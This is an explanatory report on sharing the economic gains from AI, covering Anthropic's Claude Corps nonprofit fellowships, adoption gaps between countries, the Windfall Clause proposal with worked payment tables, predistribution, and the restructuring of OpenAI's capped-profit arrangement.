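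Salaries for 1,000 fellows come to $85 million and grants for 400 hosts add $4 million, leaving about $61 million for benefits, training, evaluation and other costs. So most of the money goes to the fellows, and the food bank's clients gain only if the fellow makes the food bank work better. CodePath, a nonprofit that teaches computing to college students, employs the fellows. Another nonprofit, Social Finance, will measure the results, and Anthropic says it will use the evidence to decide how to change the programme.

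Claude Corps passes the additionality test more easily than a free tier, because competition does not force an AI company to pay a food bank's staff. It is also good marketing, because the fellows learn to use Claude, build their hosts' systems with it and spend a year showing colleagues how it works. If a host wants to keep those systems when the year ends, it may have to start paying for them. Keosha Varela, writing in Stanford Social Innovation Review, warned nonprofits about this dependence and advised them to plan how they would switch to another supplier. She also asked who would set the rules for the data, since nonprofits hold records on subjects such as abuse and homelessness.

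Varela suggested that nonprofits treat such gifts as an opening offer and also ask for shares in the company, since it may learn a great deal from working inside them. This is a reasonable request, though a single food bank has little bargaining power against Anthropic. Bella DeVaan of the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive research organisation, raised a broader objection with Gamboa. She doubted that any AI company would set aside enough profit for everyone AI affects, and argued that the public should decide what the companies owe.

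The programme is also small. Its $150 million is about what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure every day and a half in the third quarter of 2026, based on Epoch AI's figure of nearly $10 billion for the quarter. It will reach 400 or more of the well over a million nonprofits in the United States. Anthropic describes it as a model for something much larger, so its size can't be judged fairly until the company decides whether to expand it.

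### Who uses AI

Access programmes can only help people who use AI. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) reports that 27.5% of working-age people in the richer countries of the Global North used AI in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 15.4% in the Global South. The United Arab Emirates had the highest rate, at 70.1%, and the United States ranked 21st, at 31.3%. The gap between North and South was still growing, as use in the North had risen from 24.7% and was growing more than twice as fast as in the South (Microsoft, 2026).

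Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains that these numbers are estimates, which Microsoft infers from activity on its own platforms and scales up to each country's population, and that coverage is thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China. Surveys can give much higher figures. The one Brynjolfsson and colleagues used for their count of users found that 56% of American adults used generative AI in late 2025. The comparison between countries is probably more reliable than any single percentage.

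Price does not seem to be the main obstacle to using AI. ChatGPT is free in most countries, but a user needs a device, a connection and some reason to use it. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that national income explained most of the variation in Claude use between countries, with 1% higher income per person associated with about 0.7% more use per person. Strauss (2026), in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, reanalysed the company's data and found that the relationship did not hold among middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives. If he is right, AI use in those countries could rise before they become rich.

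The evidence within the United States is more encouraging. Anthropic found use spreading more evenly across the states, and calculated that it could equalise in two to five years if the trend continued. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that income was only weakly related to how much users valued AI, and that a college degree made no measurable difference. But they surveyed only users, so their result leaves out people who didn't use AI because of low income or poor schooling. How often people used AI mattered most, with regular users' median valuation about $37 a month higher than that of infrequent users.

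Early users may also pull further ahead. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that people get better results the longer they use Claude, based on an analysis of a million conversations from February 2026. Some of this may be selection, because people who get poor results are likely to stop. Large firms are also more likely to use AI. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found in 2024 that 41% of large firms used some form of it, compared with 11% of small ones. If large firms lower their production costs first and face little competition, they may pass few of the savings on to customers.

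### When pay falls along with prices

In this example, each member of a couple takes home $45,000 a year, and together they spend $80,000. One is a translator, and AI cuts her pay by 10%. They spend $8,000 a year on services that AI makes 15% cheaper, and both use a free chatbot. The pay cut and the price cut are hypothetical, and the chatbot's value comes from the March 2026 survey.

| Change over a year | If both value AI like the median user | If both value AI like the average user |
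|---|---|---|
| Translator's pay | −$4,500 | −$4,500 |
| Cheaper services | +$1,200 | +$1,200 |
| Free chatbot, two people | +$274 | +$2,988 |
| Total | −$3,026 | −$312 |

On the median value, the couple are clearly worse off. On the average value they nearly break even, but only because the calculation counts $2,988 of chatbot use as income, which they cannot use to pay rent. They are $3,300 short in cash in both columns.

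For lower prices alone to make up for the lost pay, everything the couple buy would have to become about 5.6% cheaper. AI may eventually lower prices that much, but housing, food and energy take up much of a typical budget, and cheaper translation or tax advice does little to lower their cost. Another couple with the same income, both plumbers, would get the same cheaper services and chatbot without the pay cut, and would be $1,474 better off on the median value.

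The two couples have equal access to AI, so giving everyone more of it would help the plumbers as much as the translator. Closing the $4,500 gap between them would take money for the people whose work AI has made less valuable, which a free chatbot cannot provide.

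## What was the Windfall Clause, and would it work?

Money for people like the translator could come from the companies that profit most from AI. Under the Windfall Clause, a firm would promise by contract, before making any enormous profits, to share part of them. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues developed the idea in *The Windfall Clause* (2020) at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. OpenAI was among the funders.

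The clause is meant for extreme cases. *The Windfall Clause* (2019), a shorter paper on the same proposal, defines a windfall as profits that a firm could not earn without fundamental breakthroughs in AI that transform the economy. The longer report suggests a threshold of 1% of the world's annual economic output. Some American local governments use a clause of the same name when they subsidise a sports stadium, so that the public gets something back if the owner sells the team at a large profit.

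### How the payment grows

The payment depends on a firm's yearly profit, before income tax, as a share of world output. A threshold in dollars would catch more and more ordinary firms as the economy grew. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket.

O'Keefe and colleagues offered one set of brackets as an illustration and warned that the best version might look very different. The table applies these brackets to a firm whose profit is 2% of world output. That would be about $2.56 trillion in 2026, when the world economy will pass $128 trillion, according to Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), which uses the International Monetary Fund's October forecast.

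| Bracket (profit as a share of world output) | Rate | Profit in this bracket | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0%–0.1% | 0% | $128 billion | $0 |
| 0.1%–1% | 1% | $1,152 billion | $11.5 billion |
| 1%–10% | 20% | $1,280 billion | $256 billion |
| 10%–100% | 50% | none | $0 |
| Total | | $2,560 billion | $267.5 billion |

The firm would give away a little over 10% of its profit. Before tax, it would keep at least half of every extra dollar it earned, so it would never gain by deliberately earning less.

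The 1% rate is roughly what a typical Fortune 500 company gives to charity, and the 20% rate is slightly below the average corporate tax rate worldwide. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that would have reached the 20% bracket. When they wrote, only Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, would have owed anything. Apple's 2018 profit was about 0.06% of world output.

### Where today's developers stand

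Anthropic is far from the $128 billion in annual profit at which payments start. It had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), but made an operating loss of $567 million. Its preferred measure, adjusted operating income, leaves out some costs and came to $2.5 billion, as The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports. Four quarters at that level would make $10 billion, which is about 0.008% of world output and one-thirteenth of the threshold. Even if the company had no costs, a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate would be about $68 billion, roughly half the threshold.

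The gap could close quickly, since revenue grew 47% in that quarter, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). But the payments would stay small long after that. In the same quarter, Anthropic recorded a $2 billion charge for a programme that matches donations. Under the illustrative rates, a firm would owe that much for a whole year only once its profit reached $328 billion.

Developers that belong to large technology companies are closer to the threshold. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, reported a net profit of about $132 billion for 2025. World output that year was $118.2 trillion, according to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), so Alphabet's profit was already above 0.1% of world output. Under the illustrative formula, Alphabet would have owed around $140 million, or somewhat more if the formula were applied to pre-tax profit. Most of Alphabet's profit comes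 from advertising, but the formula counts all of a company's profit.

### Why an early promise is cheap

A firm that signs early takes on a small chance of having to make very large payments far in the future. O'Keefe and colleagues gave the example, in 2010 dollars, of a firm that in 2019 had a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. If it did, it would owe about $488 billion a year. Payments that far off cost less today because money set aside now would grow in the meantime. Discounted at 10% a year, roughly the return that investors in internet software expect, all the payments from 2060 on were worth $64.9 billion in 2019. A 1% chance of owing them therefore cost the firm $649 million. For comparison, Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave $414 million that year.

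The calculation slightly understates the cost because it multiplies by 0.9 for each year of delay. Dividing by 1.1 instead, which is the usual method, gives an expected cost of about $1.1 billion. That is still small for a company that thinks it has any chance of earning $5 trillion a year.

Nobody knows which developer will earn a windfall, either. Suppose there is a 5% chance that one of five developers will, and that each is equally likely to earn it. Each then has a 1% chance of ever having to pay. If all five sign, each gives up part of a windfall it will probably never earn, in return for a promise that any rival that earns one will share it.

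The benefits to the firm, by contrast, begin when it signs. O'Keefe and colleagues expected a signatory to find it easier to recruit researchers, many of whom care about how their employers use AI, and to face less pressure for punitive taxes or nationalisation. A company with a windfall has reason to fear both. Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, fearing criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare, but the governor turned it down because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

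But the promise gets more expensive as the windfall gets more likely. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledged this, writing that "the clock is ticking." Suppose a developer now has a 10% chance of earning 2% of world output every year from 2036 onwards. It would then owe $267.5 billion a year. By the same method, dividing by 1.1 for each year, the expected cost of signing today is about $113 billion, more than a tenth of Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May 2026. These odds are invented, but if they are plausible, signing is no longer cheap.

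### Whether directors may agree to it

Company directors have to act in the interests of the corporation, so a stockholder might sue them for promising to give away hundreds of billions of dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues focused on the law of Delaware, the legal home of a large plurality of major American corporations. Delaware lets corporations give to charity, and its courts generally defer to directors' business decisions. But the courts require gifts to be "reasonable", and as a guide they have used the federal limit on tax deductions for corporate gifts, which is 10% of a year's taxable income.

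In *Sullivan v. Hammer*, the one Delaware case on the point, stockholders challenged a company's donations to a museum. The two sides disputed whether the donations were worth 7% of the company's net income or 15–17%. The court approved a settlement without deciding which figure was right, and held that the donations were within the range of reasonableness.

Under the illustrative brackets, the payment reaches 10% of profit when a firm earns about 1.9% of world output and keeps rising after that, so a very successful signatory would exceed the guideline. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the directors by what the promise was expected to cost when they made it. They compare it with stock options, which give an employee the right to buy shares later at a price fixed now. Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg a large block of options in 2005, a year in which investors valued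 the company at about $100 million. He used them in 2012 and 2013, when they were worth more than $5.3 billion before tax. Paying a chief executive $5.3 billion in 2005 would have been absurd, but granting the options was probably reasonable.

This argument is sound for a firm that signs when a windfall is unlikely. As a windfall becomes more likely, the argument weakens, and so does the argument that signing is cheap. Directors who signed away an expected $113 billion would have to point to benefits of a similar size. Directors of a public benefit corporation might have more freedom to sign, because they must also weigh a public purpose. O'Keefe and colleagues also allow that a court might depart from precedent for such an unusual contract.

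Contract law determines whether the promise binds the firm after it signs. The firm would contract with a distributor, the body that receives the money and passes it on. The distributor could then sue if the firm stopped paying. American courts also tend to enforce promises to charities even when the charity gave nothing in return.

### Could a firm hide its profits?

A signatory that owed hundreds of billions of dollars would have a strong motive to make its profits appear somewhere else. It might move them to a subsidiary, pay them out to stockholders first, or sell its AI systems to a company that had not signed.

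O'Keefe and colleagues have good answers to these tricks. The clause could bind the parent company and count the profits of all its subsidiaries. A company can legally pay dividends only out of what remains after its debts, and a windfall payment would be a debt. If the firm sold its AI systems, the sale price would count as profit. Suppose the systems are worth $3 trillion to the firm, of which the clause would take $2 trillion. Selling them for less than $3 trillion would leave the stockholders worse off than keeping them. If the buyer paid $3 trillion or more, the recipients of the windfall would lose nothing.

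A firm could more easily keep its profits low by spending. Anthropic attributed its third-quarter operating loss mainly to $5 billion of computing power that it had secured at short notice. It had good reason to buy the computing power, since customers wanted more than it could supply. A company that kept spending in this way could become the most valuable in the world while owing little or nothing under the clause. Its stockholders would not mind, because they could sell their shares at a profit. Whether a company is profitable can also depend on the measure. Anthropic had a third-quarter profit on its adjusted measure but a net loss of $23.3 billion.

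O'Keefe and colleagues thought a clause based on market value was especially promising because managers cannot push the share price down without angering stockholders. But a company can be worth a trillion dollars and have no profits to pay with, so such a company would have to hand over shares or raise cash from investors.

### Would signatories fall behind their rivals?

An investor choosing between two similar AI companies would prefer the one that had not promised to give away part of its profits. The company that had signed might then raise less money and lose to a rival that had not, in which case nobody would have to pay anything. With the invented odds above, signing would make a company worth about $113 billion less than an identical rival, which is enough to deter investors.

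O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that the firm could give the distributor shares instead of cash, and could then raise money by selling new shares whose buyers would be paid from the windfall before the distributor. This would protect new investors but leave less for everyone else, and AI developers raise so much money that there might not be much left. They did not claim to have solved the problem, and wrote that if perverse incentives proved unavoidable, the clause might not be worth pursuing.

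If all the leading developers signed together, none would be at a disadvantage to the others, but a newcomer or a foreign company could still stay out. Lower rates would make the clause easier for investors to accept, but it would also pay out less.

### Would the money come too late?

The clause depends on the profits of one firm, and people can lose work long before any firm earns a windfall. The translator who lost $4,500 a year would get nothing from it while AI companies were still spending all they earned. She might never get anything, because competition could lower prices and pass most of the gains to customers.

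Firms would owe much less under the Windfall Clause if the industry's profits were split among many of them. Suppose that ten firms each earned 0.9% of world output, or about $11.5 trillion in total. None would reach the 20% bracket, and together they would owe about $102 billion. A single firm with the same total profit would owe about $2.06 trillion, roughly twenty times as much, even though just as many workers might have lost their jobs.

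O'Keefe and colleagues accepted that the clause would help only if a windfall occurred. They intended it for one unlikely and very disruptive future, and supported other policies for other outcomes. They defended the small payments due on profits below 1% of world output because the distributor could set up its systems while the sums were still modest. A lower threshold would bring help sooner but make signing more expensive, and the low cost was the main reason for a firm to sign.

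They also argued that the promise could be valuable to the public even though it would cost firms little. People might worry less about AI if they knew that the winner would have to share. Stockholders have good reason to discount heavily a payment due in 2060, but society has less reason to discount the harm of a permanent concentration of wealth and power. This is a fair point about the distant future, but the clause would not help someone whose pay falls this year.

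### Could anyone make a giant pay?

A firm earning 2% of world output would be one of the most powerful organisations on earth. O'Keefe and colleagues considered that it might win every legal case, find loopholes, or bribe and threaten judges and lawmakers. They suggested choosing courts with wide reach and a good record of enforcing their judgments, requiring the firm to pay the distributor's legal costs, and giving the distributor a stake in the firm. They also suggested giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the firm in court.

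The small early payments would help here too, because a firm that had been paying for years could hardly claim it never meant to be bound. But none of this would work if the courts had lost their independence. O'Keefe and colleagues recognised that this problem goes well beyond the clause.

A government has more power to collect money than a charity does, which is one reason to tax windfall profits instead. O'Keefe and colleagues agreed that taxes set by elected legislatures are often more legitimate, and they did not want the clause to replace them. They proposed a voluntary contract mainly for two reasons. They thought a global tax on AI profits was politically infeasible in 2020, and national taxes mostly benefit the citizens of the country that collects them, which would probably be a rich country because the firm earning the windfall would probably be based in one. Seger and colleagues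 describe the clause as a middle way, and report a concern that taxes alone may not be enough if a few AI companies earn monopoly profits.

### Sharing before the money is made

The Windfall Clause is a voluntary form of redistribution, in which the winner collects the money and then gives some of it back. Predistribution instead shapes who owns and earns in the first place. The Yale political scientist Jacob Hacker coined that term, according to On Point's *Could 'predistribution' shrink America's wealth gap?*.

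Saffron Huang, a co-founder of the Collective Intelligence Project, called for going beyond the Windfall Clause in *Predistribution over Redistribution* (2024). She made the argument again with Sam Manning, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* (2025), when she was also a researcher at Anthropic. Huang and Manning want many more people to be able to contribute to the value that AI creates as it develops. They would rather give people equal opportunities in advance than enforce equal outcomes afterwards, and they see transformative AI as one of the best chances to reduce inequality.

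Their case is partly economic. Gardels similarly argues in *Address ‘Affordability’ By Spreading AI Wealth Around* that taxing the rich and redistributing the money does not remove the structural cause of inequality. If a few companies own the systems that do most of the work, governments have to take money from them every year, and the companies can resist each time. People who own something, or have skills that employers want, receive their income directly.

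The case for predistribution is also partly political. Huang's 2024 essay begins with a passage about the philosopher John Rawls by the political theorists Martin O'Neill and Thad Williamson, who argue that predistribution lets citizens take part in economic life as independent equals, with their self-respect secure, rather than dominated by others. Someone who lives on a yearly payment depends on whoever decides its size, as Alaskans depend on their legislators for the dividend.

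Predistribution may give people skills that AI then makes less valuable, as it did the translator's. O'Keefe and colleagues worried that technology might change so fast that workers' new skills would be out of date by the time they finished retraining. If AI can eventually do almost any job better than a person can, equal access to education will not give people an income. Owning a share of AI would still help, because owners would receive the profits whoever did the work.

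A stake in a company would also start paying much sooner than a windfall clause. The table compares the clause with a claim on 5% of a firm's profit, using the same world output of $128 trillion.

| Firm's yearly profit | Payment under the Windfall Clause | 5% of the profit |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0 | $5 billion |
| $1 trillion | $8.7 billion | $50 billion |
| $2.56 trillion | $267.5 billion | $128 billion |

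The stake is worth more than the clause until the firm's profit reaches about $1.6 trillion. A stockholder gets less cash than the table suggests, because the firm pays tax first and may reinvest the rest. A stake also costs somebody money from the start, whereas a firm can sign the clause without paying anything. O'Keefe and colleagues saw this as the clause's advantage over a public fund that bought shares in AI companies, but they acknowledged that windfall money could go into such a fund.

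### Who has signed, and what came next

The 2020 report named no signatory, and no frontier developer is publicly known to have signed a windfall clause since. Some developers have made promises that resemble variants O'Keefe and colleagues discussed. OpenAI had already capped its investors' profits when the report came out, and the report listed that cap as one possible model. Under another model, a firm would have to create new shares for a nonprofit if its profits or market value passed a set level. Anthropic's pledge is similar, but its board can choose whether to add shares when the company's value rises.

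The idea survives mainly in the Windfall Trust, a nonprofit that, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust*, aims to create a global safety net for people who lose their jobs to AI. The trust began as a plan for receiving the windfall money. Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust*, which summarizes a talk by Anna Yelizarova, one of the trust's founding researchers, describes an entity whose assets would belong to all of humanity. It would pay a basic income to the poorest people first and raise the amount over time.

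Who is paid first makes a great difference. The $267.5 billion in the worked example would give everyone alive about $32 a year, or the roughly 800 million people in extreme poverty more than $330 a year each, a large sum for someone living on less than $3 a day. O'Keefe and colleagues liked cash payments but did not want to rely on them alone. They cited the charity evaluator GiveWell, which had found that preventing malaria did more good per dollar than cash, and they noted that a universal payment would be poorly aimed at the people AI had harmed.

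Yelizarova, in *The Missing Institution*, has since argued that planning for a global dividend system should begin now. But a trust cannot pay out money that no company has promised it, and Windfall Trust now also works with governments. Its *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* warns that few policymakers are developing specific responses to economic disruption from AI, and presents a guide for them.

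OpenAI's 2026 list of policy projects, *new policy ideas for the intelligence age*, includes the Windfall Trust's national working groups on AI and the economy. It also includes a plan by the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington research organisation, to design a prototype of "livelihood insurance". The insurance would pay out when a whole occupation changed, so a translator could receive help even if no AI company had made a profit.

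## What happened to OpenAI's cap on investors' profits?

In 2019, OpenAI capped what each investor could earn and promised everything above the caps to a nonprofit whose mission was to make AI benefit all of humanity. This was close to the windfall clause that O'Keefe and colleagues published a year later. OpenAI dropped the arrangement in October 2025, and the nonprofit now owns about a quarter of the company instead. Whether the public gained or lost from this change depends mostly on how much OpenAI ends up being worth, and partly on terms that the company has never published.

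### From donations to capped profits

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit and expected donations to pay for its research. Musk put in $38 million over the first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Computing costs soon outgrew what donors would give. OpenAI wrote in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, that GPT-3, its 2020 language model, needed over 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released two years earlier. As a nonprofit, OpenAI had no shares to sell to investors or offer its staff.

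In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, under the nonprofit's control. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company. Each investor and employee agreed with the company in advance on a maximum return, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. For the first investors, who included the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures, the maximum was 100 times their money. TechCrunch calculated at the time that someone who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. If that stake earned $5 billion, the other $4 billion would go to the nonprofit.

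The contracts also put the mission ahead of profit. Investors signed a statement that the company's obligation to its Charter came first, even if this cost them some or all of their stake. Only board members without a financial stake could vote on payments to investors.

OpenAI grew so much that the cap could have mattered, even though 100 times one's money sounds like hardly any limit and TechCrunch reported fears that the new company would end up no different from other AI start-ups. Leaving dilution aside, an early investor who bought in when the company was worth $3 billion would have reached the cap once it was worth $300 billion. By May 2026 OpenAI's valuation was $852 billion, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*.

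### How the cap changed

OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors, since they were taking less risk. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not part of the first round, so the often-quoted cap of 100 times the amount invested did not necessarily apply to OpenAI's most important backer. OpenAI has not disclosed the details of the later caps.

*Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that OpenAI is better described as a company that tends to negotiate caps with its investors than as a "capped-profit company". The post also cites 2023 reports in The Information and The Economist that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. OpenAI has not acknowledged this change.

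If the reports were right, the change was large. A cap of 100 times the investment, rising 20% a year, would reach about 620 times after ten years and more than 3,800 times after twenty. An investor still below the cap whose stake grew by less than 20% a year would never reach it. The nonprofit would have kept its claim to profits above the cap, but there might never have been such profits.

### What replaced the cap

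In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and a separate nonprofit would do charitable work in areas such as health care and education. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a group of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee, cites reports from January 2025 that the nonprofit would receive about $30 billion. This was between 9% and 19% of the company, depending on the valuation used.

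Nonprofits, labour leaders and former employees objected, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed for changes. In May 2025 the board decided that the nonprofit would stay in control. Before the deal closed, board chair Bret Taylor announced in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC* that the nonprofit's stake would exceed $100 billion.

OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, valued this stake at about $130 billion, which implies the company was worth about $500 billion. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. All shareholders now own the same type of ordinary stock, with no cap on returns. Under the old arrangement, the nonprofit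 reportedly had about 2% of the equity, plus the right to all returns above the caps.

The Foundation also holds a special class of shares that lets it appoint all of the company's directors and dismiss them at any time. Other stockholders can dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

Finally, the Foundation has a warrant, a right to obtain more shares later at a price fixed now. It gets these shares only if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years, which would take growth of almost 17% a year until 2040. The further the price rises above that level, the more shares the Foundation gets, but OpenAI has not disclosed how many. Because the condition depends on the price per share, the company could become worth more than $5 trillion by selling new shares and still not meet it.

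The nonprofit's tax filing for 2025 lists $140.2 billion of equity in the company and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). If those rights are the warrant, it was worth about a fifth as much as the equity.

### The cap and the stake in numbers

Comparing the two arrangements requires an assumption about the size of the caps, so the table uses combined caps of $500 billion, $2 trillion and $20 trillion. Investors and employees would collect that much first, and the nonprofit would get everything after it. The table treats the company's worth as the total it will ever pay its owners, and leaves out the warrant, dilution and the 2% that the nonprofit already had.

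| If the company is worth | Cap, assumed total $500 billion | Cap, assumed total $2 trillion | Cap, assumed total $20 trillion | 26% stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $500 billion | $0 | $0 | $260 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.5 trillion | $8 trillion | $0 | $2.6 trillion |
| $100 trillion | $99.5 trillion | $98 trillion | $80 trillion | $26 trillion |
| The cap gives the nonprofit more above | $676 billion | $2.7 trillion | $27 trillion | |

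The stake and the cap are always worth the same to the nonprofit when the company is worth about 1.35 times the total of the caps. Below that value the stake is better, because it earns something from the first dollar of profit, and above it the cap is better by an amount that grows quickly. With caps of $2 trillion and a company worth $10 trillion, the Foundation would need to own 80% of OpenAI to match what it gave up. The warrant would have to supply 54% in addition to its 26% stake, which seems very unlikely.

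A small chance that OpenAI becomes very valuable makes the cap the better deal on average. Suppose that the caps total $2 trillion and that OpenAI will end up worth either $1 trillion or $10 trillion. The cap then has the higher expected value if the chance of $10 trillion is more than about 5%.

If the caps rose 20% a year, as reported, caps that totalled $2 trillion in 2025 would total about $12.4 trillion by 2035. If the company were worth $10 trillion then, the nonprofit would get nothing under the cap and $2.6 trillion from its stake. The public may therefore have lost much less than the original promise suggests, because OpenAI may already have given up much of that promise in 2023.

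A charity could also reasonably prefer the stake even if it were worth somewhat less on average, because the stake has value in modest outcomes as well as spectacular ones, and the Foundation can start selling shares years before the company reaches any cap. Under the old arrangement, the nonprofit would have been paid last, so the translator whose pay AI had cut by $4,500 would have waited a long time for help.

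### Was the cap holding OpenAI back?

OpenAI's main defence is that the cap made it hard to raise money. In its letter to California, it said that many investors had declined to take part in recent funding rounds because the structure did not offer ordinary equity, and that the investments it did secure depended on changing the structure soon. Its rivals had no such difficulty, with Meta planning to spend up to $65 billion on AI in 2025 and Google having committed $75 billion.

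This account comes from an interested party, but the need for money is real. OpenAI is on track to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. Selling shares to raise such sums also dilutes the Foundation's stake. If OpenAI sold $85 billion of new shares at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money, the Foundation's 26% would drop to about 23.4%.

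If ending the cap makes the company bigger, the table understates the relative value of the stake, since 26% of a large company can be worth more than the excess profits of a small one. But the company would often have to be much bigger. Suppose again that the caps total $2 trillion. If OpenAI would have been worth $3 trillion with the cap, the nonprofit would have received $1 trillion, and the company would have to be worth $3.85 trillion without the cap for the Foundation to do as well. If it would have been worth $10 trillion with the cap, it would have to be worth almost $31 trillion without it. OpenAI's defence is therefore weak if the cap only slowed the growth of a company that would have become very valuable anyway, though it is strong if the cap threatened the company's survival.

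Critics can also point out that when OpenAI introduced the cap, it expected success to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and employees. By that forecast, nearly all the money would have been above the caps, in the part that the nonprofit has now given up. Not For Private Gain says the deal would be acceptable if the nonprofit's stake and warrant together came close to the expected value of its old rights, based on the projections that OpenAI shows to its investors. It says this is unlikely, and that otherwise the deal is "a loss for the public, for whose benefit these funds were promised." Outsiders cannot check whether the values are close, because OpenAI has published neither the old caps nor the terms of the warrant.

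The group also worries that the warrant rewards haste. A committee of the Foundation can stop OpenAI from releasing a dangerous model, but a long delay might keep the share price below the level at which the warrant pays. The criticism is fair, though the cap had much the same defect, because the nonprofit stood to receive almost nothing under it unless the company became enormous.

### What the attorneys general required

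OpenAI's Charter declares a duty to humanity, but humanity cannot sue to enforce it. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Kathy Jennings, the attorney general, began her review in October 2024 and hired the investment bank Moelis to help analyse the recapitalization. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities that hold assets in that state.

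Both agreed, on conditions, not to object to the restructuring. The Foundation keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors, and the company has the same mission as the Foundation. On questions of safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if it is within OpenAI's own risk limits. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings. The company must also let the Foundation use its models and research.

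The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) adds ways to monitor the company. OpenAI must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change in the company's mission or a reduction of its own special rights. The San Francisco Superior Court settles disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone. No other frontier developer's promise to share has this much legal backing, since a public official can take OpenAI to court for breaking specific terms.

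But the terms mostly protect safety and control, and have little to do with money. The memorandum does not require the Foundation to give away a minimum amount or to start by a certain date. It also does not fix the Foundation's stake at 26%, so issuing new shares can reduce it. The rule that the mission comes first applies only to safety and security. The directors may weigh stockholders' returns against the mission when they set prices, decide how much to offer for free or decide whether to pay dividends, as in any public benefit corporation.

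The Foundation's control also depends on directors who serve on both boards. When the restructuring took effect, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, including Altman, the company's chief executive. The attorneys general required one more of them to leave the company's board within a year and ordered annual training on directors' duties for those who remained on both. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

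The nonprofit's board tried once to use its control over the company, dismissing Altman in November 2023, but had to take him back within days after almost all employees backed him. OpenAI has since added directors and tightened its rules on conflicts of interest, but a board that wanted to put the public's share ahead of the company's growth would probably meet the same resistance from employees, and now from ordinary stockholders too.

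### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018 and later founded the rival company xAI, sued in 2024. He accused Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, of "stealing a charity". He asked for $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring, according to The Free Press Journal. OpenAI called the suit an attempt to sabotage a competitor.

On May 18, 2026, a nine-person jury in Oakland, California, unanimously rejected Musk's case against OpenAI after about two hours, finding that he had sued too late. The law allowed three years for his claim that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust and two for his claim that its leaders had unjustly enriched themselves. Musk testified that he did not understand what had happened until 2023, but the jurors found that any harm to him came before the cut-off dates. These ranged from August 2021 to August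 2022, depending on the claim, according to IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it immediately. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding, Fortune (2026) reported.

Musk announced that he would appeal. No court has ruled on whether OpenAI broke a promise to its donors or to the public when it turned towards profit. The time limit for suing is poorly suited to such a gradual change. OpenAI moved from donations to capped returns to ordinary shares over ten years. Anyone who sued after the first step would have had little harm to show, but waiting for proof risked missing the deadline.

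### A shorter mission

OpenAI also changed how it described its purpose over these years. In 2019 it planned to fulfil its mission mainly by "attempting to build safe AGI and share the benefits with the world." The current description includes only the goal of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, not how OpenAI plans to achieve it.

OpenAI also changed how it described its goal in the nonprofit's annual tax filings. In early filings, it said it aimed to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and wanted the benefits of AI to spread as widely and evenly as possible. The filing for 2023 still contained the phrase about financial return and a promise that AI would "safely" benefit humanity. In the filing for 2024, OpenAI dropped both, along with any mention of how evenly the benefits should spread.

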